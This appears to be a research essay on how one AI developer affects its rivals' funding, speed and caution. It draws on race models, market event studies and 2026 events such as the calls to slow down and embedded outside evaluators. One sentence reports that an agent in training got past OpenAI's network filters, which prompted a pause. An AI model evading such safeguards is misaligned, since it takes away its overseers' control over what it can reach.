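Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who believes that AI threatens humanity, led Anthropic's first big funding round, of $124 million. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* quotes him in 2023 saying he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had liked Anthropic's focus on safety, but also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development.

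Tallinn later answered critics of his investment in Anthropic in an online discussion. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded the company from the start. He said that outcome did not seem obviously better to him, though the difference might not be visible yet. He added that he spends the proceeds of his AI investments on AI safety, and that his philanthropy is needed most if AI advances quickly.

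Tallinn is in effect assuming that none of his investment was new money for AI. But the investors he displaced still had their money. If they put it into another frontier developer rather than a company outside AI, his investment enlarged the field by up to its full amount. He would have kept careless money out of AI altogether only if the careless investors had no other AI company worth backing.

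Tallinn's critics replied that an early investor known for fearing AI gives a company a sign of approval as well as money, and that investing can make it socially harder for him to criticise the company later. They would have preferred that people worried about AI jointly refuse to help start another such company. Tallinn accepted that this signal had made him hesitate. He found it plausible, though unclear, that investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic recruit its first employees. One critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

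The two sides therefore nearly agree about the money but still disagree about the people. If early researchers joined partly because of who the investors were, a company funded by venture capitalists would have been different and perhaps weaker. Someone could ask Anthropic's first few dozen employees what they would have done if ordinary venture capitalists had funded the company, though their memories may now be biased in favor of the choice they made.

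Both of Anthropic's best-known early backers have since called for a slowdown or a halt. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, told the New York Times that he and his wife had invested "to promote safety, not racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The couple moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025. Tallinn now wants to stop AI training while leaving current models in use (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). These calls don't show that either man's investment did harm, because someone can believe that his own money made no difference and still want everyone to stop.

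### Measuring the effect

Economists often use an event study to find out how investors react to news. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market

If the market rises 2 percent on the day of a release and a chipmaker's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, the predicted rise in the shares is 3 percent. If they actually rise 5 percent, the abnormal return is 2 percent. Averaging over many releases reduces the influence of unrelated news.

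*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studied 29 frontier model releases from five developers and 36 releases from smaller developers. It sorted companies by how closely their shares had tracked AI over the previous 13 weeks. Around releases, shares of the most exposed companies outperformed those of the least exposed, and the effect was stronger for frontier models. Investors evidently treat frontier releases as news about AI in general, which fits the idea that one developer's result can attract money to others.

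Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around the dates of 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Falls of this size were rarer around randomly chosen dates in the same years. Yields fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Lower yields make data centres cheaper to finance, but also houses and factories. Andrews and Farboodi could not tell whether investors expected slower growth, feared an extreme outcome less, or had some other reason to want safe bonds.

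Event studies are weakest at separating one developer's effect from another's. When companies release models every few weeks, a six-week reaction to one release overlaps with the reaction to the next. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) therefore estimates the effects of overlapping releases in a single regression. This works for average effects across a group of releases, but it can't reliably separate the effects of two releases from the same week.

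The market used for comparison may also have moved because of the news. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives the example of bad news at the chipmaker Intel that raises the share price of its rival AMD. An industry index containing AMD then rises, so the predicted return for Intel is too high and its loss looks too large. Similarly, if a Claude release lifts every technology share, comparing Nvidia with a technology index hides part of the effect. A similar difficulty arose in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which studied an Anthropic-related event on 24 February 2026. Trading in the technology vendors roughly doubled, but so did trading in the control companies.

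Comparing matched firms avoids some of this. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, matched Taiwanese companies that investors associate with AI to similar companies outside it. The AI companies' shares did better after OpenAI's announcements, and the gap widened over longer periods. But if investors sold shares in the matched companies to buy the AI ones, the gap overstates the gain. The method is also hard to apply to frontier developers, because there are too few to match with one another and all of them hear the news.

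Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what companies spend. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Claude* describes how shares in cybersecurity companies fell when Anthropic released a tool that finds flaws in code. Investors feared for those companies' business, but they did not necessarily move the money into AI. A study of funding would need to establish when investors agreed terms, what they had planned to invest before the result, and what else they were considering. Anthropic's listing makes part of this possible, because large American fund managers must report their holdings every quarter. Those reports will show which shares the buyers sold, but not what private investors would otherwise have done.

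*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) examined an index of AI hiring across 27 countries. Countries that received more venture capital tended to have more AI hiring the next year, but the link disappeared when the analysis left out fixed differences between countries and years. The index measures AI's share of hiring, so it can rise when companies cut other jobs without hiring more AI staff.

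Career histories would be more useful, since they show who came from a rival, who came from outside and who left a safety job. They cannot show what a recruit would have done without the offer. The closest substitute is to look at what happened to people who reached the last round of a developer's interviews and narrowly missed out. If 70 percent of them went to other frontier developers within a year, about 70 percent of the people hired would probably have done the same without the offer. The estimate would be least reliable for the dozens of people who, according to Samin, would work only at Anthropic, because they may differ from everyone else in the last round.

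## How one developer changes its rivals' speed and caution

Extra money and staff let rivals go faster. A strong competitor can also change how rivals use the resources they already have. It may lead them to release a model sooner, test it less or accept a danger they would otherwise have fixed, but sometimes it gives them a reason to wait.

### When a rival hurries and when it waits

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is testing a new model. The first week of tests saves it an expected $100 million in later damage, the second saves $80 million, and the third through sixth save $60 million, $40 million, $20 million and $10 million. If nobody else sells a similar model, each week of delay costs $15 million in sales, so the company tests for five weeks. If a competitor releases one, each week of delay costs $50 million, so the company stops after three. The company doesn't count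 damage to other people unless the law makes it pay for that damage.

Competition can also make a company more careful about faults that customers notice. A coding agent that deletes its users' files will lose sales to one that doesn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, partly because this spending is hard to separate from improving the product. It also argues that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, where the benefit comes later than the next release.

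Some rivals wait because they can learn from whoever releases first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each release now or spend a period testing. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, because it collects data from users and because customers find it costly to switch. But its release also shows everyone whether the technology is safe, and since the two companies' systems are similar, the other learns about its own system without having to release it. When the technology is probably safe, both may release without testing. When it is more likely to be unsafe, each may wait, hoping the other releases first. When the risk is higher still, neither releases.

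In some cases, each company would wait if it expected the other to wait, and release if it expected the other to release. A single release announcement could then lead both to release. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. If a catastrophe can't be reversed, waiting to see what happens to a competitor doesn't protect against it.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

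*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

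A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large *µ* means that skill affects who wins much more than cutting corners on safety does.

Start with teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in *n*. The two sides balance when s × e / µ = 1 / n, so

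risk of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if *µ* is at least e × n. The number of teams and their enmity enter only as a product. Removing one of three teams therefore does exactly as much good as keeping all three and cutting their enmity by a third.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* at 1.5 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these risks:

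| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Only its own | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 63% | 70% |

Losing one team lowers the risk in every row. But if skill matters more and enmity is lower, losing a team can raise the risk. With *µ* at 4, *e* at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 3.1 percent with three teams and 4.7 percent with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is more likely to win when there are fewer teams.

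The effect of removing a company also depends on which one leaves, which the last row of the table doesn't show. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and *e* is 1, the lead is 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. If the runner-up leaves, the lead grows to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. If the leader leaves, the new lead is 0.4 and the risk is 60 percent. If the third team leaves, the risk stays at 80 percent. AI developers are closer to this case of public capability than to the first case, since benchmarks show roughly how capable each developer is, although they don't cover unreleased models.

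The model includes the pressure to cut corners on safety but not the benefit of delay. It leaves out time, so teams can't use a slower race to learn how to build safer systems.

### Firms with limited resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of those resources from safety to speed.

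A simplified race with invented values, much cruder than the economists' own model, shows why. Suppose *n* equal firms each divide their resources between speed and safety. A firm's chance of being first is its share of all the spending on speed. If it wins, the chance of catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources that it put into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. Each firm adds speed until a better chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger of its own system, which happens when

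fraction spent on speed = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)

| Firms | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff of staying in | Expected payoff of dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |

With more than three firms, every firm expects the race to leave it worse off than if nobody had built AGI. They all stay in anyway, because a firm that drops out still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, and it gives up its own chance of winning. Dziuda gives the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars to build it.

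If one of three firms leaves and the other two take over its resources, the risk in this example falls from 25 to 20 percent and total spending on speed falls by a fifth. The third firm's presence therefore multiplies the risk by 1.25. If its resources leave the industry instead, the risk still falls to 20 percent, but spending on speed falls by almost half.

The economists' most surprising result is that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk when few enough firms are racing that their expected payoff is positive, and raises it when there are enough firms to make that payoff negative. The simplified race behaves the same way if firms also care less about distant outcomes. With two firms, the expected payoff from staying in the race is positive, so each has reason to go carefully and keep its chance of a good result. Extra resources bring that result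 closer and make it worth more, and the risk falls from 25 percent towards 20. With four firms, the expected payoff is negative, so each would rather make its own attempt before another firm causes a catastrophe. Extra resources also bring that danger closer, and the risk rises from 25 percent towards 27.

Under the model, there are two reasons to expect more caution when a developer closes and its chips pass to one or two surviving firms. But all firms in the model are alike, so it can't be used to predict the effect of losing the most careful one.

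### Two rivals or three?

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that the danger could be greatest with two rivals, and that adding more could make them less reckless.

In this model each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but past some unknown point they destroy everyone. Let *π* be the value of winning compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and *α* how strongly a technical advantage decides the winner. The pressure on *N* players to loosen their restrictions is

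α × π × (N − 1) / (N × (N + π))

Players can settle on a level of restriction only if this pressure is no greater than the percentage drop in the chance of survival from loosening the restrictions by 1 percent.

When *α* is 1, removing one of three players raises the pressure if the prize is worth less than the loss and lowers it if the prize is worth more. With a prize worth a fifth of the loss, the pressure rises by 9 percent, from 0.042 to 0.045. With a prize worth five times the loss, it falls by 14 percent. A company that seriously expects a catastrophe to kill everyone should value the prize at less than the loss, in which case the pressure is highest in a two-company race.

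The two models differ in what causes the catastrophe. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a firm's carelessness matters only if it wins. Each firm is less likely to win when it has more competitors, so it has less reason to be careful. In Polborn's earlier model, the least careful player can destroy everyone whether or not it wins. The danger of being careless is therefore the same however many players there are, while a small advantage becomes less likely to decide the contest as players are added. The first model better describes a race to build one decisive system, while the second is better suited to dangers that any released AI model can create, such as help with a biological weapon.

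In the earlier model, it also matters which player leaves. All players end up with the same restrictions, because a player that is more careful than the least careful one weakens its own technology without making anyone safer. How strict those restrictions are depends only on the player who most wants to win. Everyone can be more careful if that player leaves, while the departure of a more cautious player only reduces the number of players.

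### The suicide region

Another model explains why even a very large catastrophe might not slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who could each deploy AGI. The system is safe with probability *π* (here a probability, not Polborn's prize) and worth *V* to whoever deploys it first. Deployment costs *I*, and a catastrophe costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything,

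payoff to the leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

payoff to the follower = −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *V* is above I / π, however large *D* is. A player with no competitor would wait until deployment was worth its full risk, which requires *V* to be above (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If *π* is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20, a player with a competitor deploys once the system is worth 1.25, while a player alone waits until it is worth 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because players there deploy even though they expect a loss. A worse catastrophe widens the region. Doubling *D*, for example, raises the upper limit to 11.25 and leaves the lower limit at 1.25.

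Tan thinks the result also holds for more than two players, because the catastrophe cancels out between every pair. If so, going from three developers to two changes nothing. A developer becomes cautious again only when it is the only one left, or when it leads and can be sure that everyone else is far behind.

The cancellation depends on using the same *π* in both lines, which assumes that if one player holds back, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. This is the replaceability claim. If the rival would instead take another year, and a year of safety research raised *π* from 0.8 to 0.85, waiting would reduce the first player's expected loss from catastrophe by 1 unit. That player would then deploy only if the system was worth at least 2.5, twice the earlier figure, and *D* would again affect its decision.

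Tan relaxes the assumption in one direction by letting a player think its own system is safer than its rival's. Such a player gains an extra D × (its own *π* − the rival's *π*) by going first. If a developer puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 75, this "saviour premium" is worth 1, which cancels the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy however little its system was worth. The more the developer fears a catastrophe, the larger the premium. Tan names Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who reason this way. At most one of them can be right that his company is the safest, though all three may sincerely believe it.

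A developer could also reduce its rivals' incentive to rush by sharing the prize. If the follower received a quarter of the value, the players in this example would wait until the system was worth 2.5 instead of 1.25.

### Evidence that companies cut corners

The models describe incentives, but it is harder to show that companies respond to them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points to a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Tan cites OpenAI's 2024 decision to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, after the team's two leaders resigned. The resignations are evidence of a dispute over priorities, but they don't show how long OpenAI tested its models, or that it would have tested them longer without Anthropic or Google.

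Even an accurate figure for testing time can be misread. A company that cuts testing from 30 days to 10 may have given in to pressure, or it may be using AI systems to run 20 times as many tests a day. A comparison should cover what the testers looked for, how much of the testing they finished before release, and whether the company held back a model that failed.

OpenAI's competitor clause permits it to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. This is a written plan to react to rivals, but OpenAI might never use it.

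### Would rivals exploit a slowdown or match it?

Karnofsky expects that if one developer paused alone, some companies just behind the frontier would treat it as an opportunity. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn expect the reverse, at least when a firm can credibly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly. In their model, its competitors then have less to fear from being beaten and should slow down too.

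The disagreement matters because the case for racing usually takes the rival's choice as fixed. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out that case as a game in which two players each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. But they argue that a player's own choice affects whether its rival races. Suppose the rival always races if the player races, and holds back with probability *m* if the player holds back. Holding back is then worth 3*m* on average and racing is worth 2, so holding back is better if *m* is above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs is meaningful, so the two-thirds threshold is just an illustration.

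Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought joint restraint very unlikely. In 2024 he called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). In 2026 the heads of the leading American companies began to say they wanted to slow down.

### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

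Three leaders of Anthropic's rivals endorsed the essay on the same day, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond if Anthropic actually slowed down, because endorsing an essay requires almost no sacrifice. The essay asked for three things. Amodei committed Anthropic to act alone only on the first, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The second, limits on the speed of progress, required cooperation from the other companies and some help from governments, and the third required cooperation from China. Altman called the first a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety.

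Opponents answered the same day. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Berkowitz reports that Sacks and other influential people in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up, and that nobody in China had similarly changed their mind. ABC News listed pushback from President Trump, the profit motive and competition from abroad among the obstacles.

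Amodei partly accepts the argument about China. He says democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or those developers would pull ahead. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's best open-weight model was about seven and a half months behind the frontier. If the gap is still that long, the total delay under his rule could be at most seven or eight months, less than the "extra year or two" he hopes to gain.

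Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but thought his proposals all happened to benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race. He pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He also doubted that evaluators could restrain a company unless the government forced it to let them in. UChicago Harris gives a less personal explanation of why executives ask for regulation. A rule that binds every company relieves each of the pressure to cut corners, so a company can want the rule and still refuse to slow down first.

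### What had changed by December

| When | Event | Words or action | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI halts some training for two weeks | Action | No |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and three rivals' leaders agree | Words | Mostly |
| 20 September | OpenAI begins a wider pause | Action | No |
| October | Anthropic gives METR staff employee-like access | Action | No |
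| November | OpenAI announces agreements with four outside assessors | Action | No |
| 30 November | Anthropic says it will delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks | Promise, just begun | No |

OpenAI kept Altman's promise about evaluators within about two months, through agreements it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But outside evaluators don't slow a company down unless somebody acts on what they find. The actions that did cause delays were all decisions by one company about its own work. Limits that bind several companies were still a proposal in November, when Amodei outlined a law to impose them. By then, a White House accord had also recommended steps on evaluators similar to his.

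Both companies gave up some time without a law requiring it, which is more than Sacks's dare implied they would do but far less than the executives had endorsed. Both also kept releasing stronger models that autumn. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz still describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence and thinks this leads others to race as well.

One sequence of events seems to fit Karnofsky's prediction that rivals would exploit a slowdown, with Anthropic as the company that gained. OpenAI put off selling shares, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. Two months later Anthropic completed its own sale and raised a record sum. Anthropic had been preparing the sale since before OpenAI's announcement, so it would probably have gone ahead anyway. It may still have gained from OpenAI's restraint, because investors may have been more eager while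 OpenAI was not selling shares.

Anthropic's six-week delay also provides little evidence so far. It is less than a week old, so competitors have hardly had time to respond, and their next models were in preparation long before it. OpenAI's pauses are the better test of Tan's claim that a limited disaster will not slow the race. The attack on Hugging Face was that kind of warning, and OpenAI stopped some of its training afterwards. However, Tan's game is about the final decision to deploy AGI, and a developer gives up much less by stopping for two weeks well before that point.

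### Telling a reaction from a shared cause

Some of what happened on 12 September had causes other than Amodei's essay, even though three endorsements followed it within nine hours. Altman explained the decision not to sell shares in an interview recorded on the Friday, before the essay appeared, and OpenAI had already halted training in August. All four companies had spent the summer reading about the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, and members of Congress were demanding action 51 days before an election. Any of these could have made several companies more cautious at once, even if none had paid attention to the others.

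Companies can also seem to provoke one another into going faster when they are responding to the same cause. If a new generation of chips reaches three developers in the same month, all three may release stronger models in the same quarter. The first release will appear to have prompted the other two.

A researcher can remove part of the shared cause by comparing a developer that competes directly with the one that moved and a developer that does not:

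reaction = change at the direct competitor − change at the other developer

Suppose a company releases a coding agent. A competitor in coding then cuts its planned testing from 30 days to 20, while a developer that sells mainly image models cuts its own from 30 to 26. If the image developer is not reacting to the release, its four-day cut estimates the effect of pressures on the whole industry, and the other six days of the competitor's cut are about how much it reacted to the release. This estimate is valid only if that month's changes in chip supply, safety scares and new laws affected both developers equally. Few AI companies are insulated enough from the others to serve as the comparison.

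Companies' plans matter as much as their release dates. An outsider can see that a model came out on 5 November, but not that the company had meant to release it on the 20th. At the start of each month, embedded evaluators could record each company's intended release date and unfinished tests, then publish the records a year later. Outsiders would then know what each company had planned before its rival moved.

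Researchers should also look for moves that a developer made for reasons unrelated to its competitors. OpenAI's September pause is a fair candidate, because it began when an agent in training got past the network filters, and no rival could have known the date in advance. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind then moved releases earlier than they had planned on 19 September, that would be some evidence that they exploited the pause. One short pause, a week after the calls to slow down, could show little on its own, but ten such accidents at different companies might show more.

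If Armstrong and colleagues are right about races in which developers know each other's capabilities, the leader should test its models for longer when it is further ahead. Researchers could check this by comparing leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index with testing times, which the evaluators could supply. If testing times don't vary with the lead, the main pressure on the leader probably comes from something other than its rivals, such as its investors.

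To express rivals' response as a multiplier on total risk, an analyst needs to estimate how the developer changes both their caution and their speed. Suppose rivals have a 70 percent chance of building the decisive system, and the developer's presence leads them to cut tests, which makes their systems 10 percent more hazardous. That multiplies total risk by 1.07. If its presence also leads them to hurry, bringing dangerous capabilities forward by two months, and each year of preparation cuts risk by 17 percent, the lost time multiplies risk by another 1.03. The combined multiplier is about 1.10. If the rivals instead waited two months to learn from the developer's mistakes, and used the time to make their systems 10 percent less hazardous, the multiplier would be about 0.90.

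## Whether rivals copy a developer's safety practices

A developer can also make its rivals more careful by setting an example. When it adopts a safety practice, job candidates, customers, journalists or lawmakers press other companies to do the same. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top". If it works, the developer's example reduces the risk from other companies' systems.

### Recruits who explain why they said no

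In November 2026 Amodei described how hiring can encourage rivals to adopt responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and he says many joined because they knew the company for some such practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

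The account is plausible because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei doesn't name any of the practices or companies, so outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz adds that a candidate who wants to seem a good fit for Anthropic has a reason to cite the practice whether or not they care about it. The number of candidates who cite it is therefore a poor measure of what recruits want, and rivals may overestimate how much they care. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

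Recruits also have limited leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival loses five researchers a year over some practice and values each at $10 million more than whoever it hires instead. Matching the practice is then worth $50 million a year to the rival, so it would spend $5 million on writing a safety policy but wouldn't delay a model by a month if that cost $500 million in sales. Recruits can reward only what they can see, so a rival may win most of them back with a weaker practice of the same name. If practices spread through competition for recruits, cheap and visible ones should spread fastest, and the copies should often be weaker than the original.

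### Written safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first company framework for managing catastrophic risks in September 2023. Williams and Freund report that many of the 11 companies that later published frameworks modelled them on Anthropic's. They add that these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, the EU published the code of practice that spells out the relevant duties under its Act, and the governors of California and New York signed their laws in September and December 2025.

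The laws may matter more than the safety policies that rivals copied voluntarily, because they also bind companies that don't care what recruits think and are harder for companies to drop. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so rewriting its own policy in February 2026 did not release it from them.

Much of this might have happened without Anthropic. METR developed the idea with Karnofsky and others, and could have taken it to OpenAI or Google DeepMind instead. Governments were also pressing for commitments. Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025.

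The timing suggests different causes for different companies. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic and long before the Seoul deadline. Anthropic's example may have hurried it, although OpenAI had announced a few days before the Bletchley summit that it was writing such a policy. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, which suggests that the deadline prompted them. But the promise alone was not enough, since Z.ai also signed it and still has no published framework.

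Anthropic may also have influenced the governments. Officials could more easily ask for a framework once one company had shown that it could write one. The most likely effect of Anthropic's example is that other companies' frameworks arrived some months sooner and looked more like Anthropic's. How much that reduced risk depends on the frameworks' quality, and the median framework scored only 18 percent in SaferAI's ratings.

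### Evaluators who work inside the company

The second practice spread much faster. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Altman made the same promise that day.

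Six days later, Anthropic published *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), in which Anthropic and the consulting firm each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI first set its own terms on 22 September, publishing four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' inner workings).

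The terms differ a good deal. The table draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
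|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

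METR works at both companies, so its work there offers the closest comparison. Its first assessment at OpenAI covers only the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, though METR can set its own priorities within that scope. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI gave these groups access voluntarily, but he says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and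 that it expects to deepen them. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

Anthropic's own version has limits too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could disclose the redactions and still publish its main conclusions. Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its access. If Gyges is right, OpenAI has copied a practice that was already weak. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

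### What OpenAI might have done anyway

Outsiders were gaining access well before September. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. On 28 July METR outlined the access outsiders would need to investigate models after an incident.

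The summer's incidents then raised demand for oversight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, links them to the later calls for a slower pace and discussion of outside evaluators. NPR notes that Altman's promise came after both the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's announcement. The timing therefore doesn't show which of the two prompted it.

A third possible cause is the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In November, OpenAI presented its four agreements as fulfilling that pledge and did not mention Altman's September promise.

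So OpenAI would probably have let in more outsiders in 2026 even without Anthropic. Anthropic's most distinctive contribution, and the part of the practice easiest to trace to it, was the standard of employee-like access. Altman adopted that standard within hours, but OpenAI's agreements don't yet meet it.

### Evidence of one developer's influence

The best evidence would be rivals' dated drafts and meeting minutes. If OpenAI had already drafted a plan for embedded assessors in August, Amodei's essay affected at most the announcement. If the first draft dates from the week after the essay and cites it, the essay probably mattered a great deal.

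Amodei's claim about recruits is also testable. Rivals could count how many candidates mentioned a practice when declining an offer, before and after Anthropic adopted it. An independent group could then ask the same people anonymously why they chose Anthropic, which would reduce the problem that Mowshowitz describes. If losing recruits leads rivals to copy a practice, the companies that lose the most people to Anthropic should copy it first.

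Some practices are better tests of whether rivals copy Anthropic than safety frameworks or embedded evaluators, because fewer other people were asking for them. One is Anthropic's promise not to use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule within a year, Anthropic's example would be the most likely cause. Shared wording would help show where a rival got the details, but not that the rival would have done nothing without Anthropic's example.

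An estimate should then discount the benefit by the chance that rivals would have adopted the practice anyway. Suppose rivals have a 70 percent chance of building the decisive system, and a copied practice makes their systems 10 percent less hazardous. If they would never have adopted it without the developer's example, that example cuts total risk by 0.7 × 0.10, or 7 percent, which is a multiplier of 0.93. If there was a 60 percent chance that they would have adopted it in time, the reduction is 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.4, or 2.8 percent, and the multiplier is about 0.97.

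### Did other companies drop their promises to pause?

Weaker practices can spread in the same way. When the strictest company lowers its standard, recruits who care about that standard have no better company to join, so its rivals lose a reason to keep their own standards.

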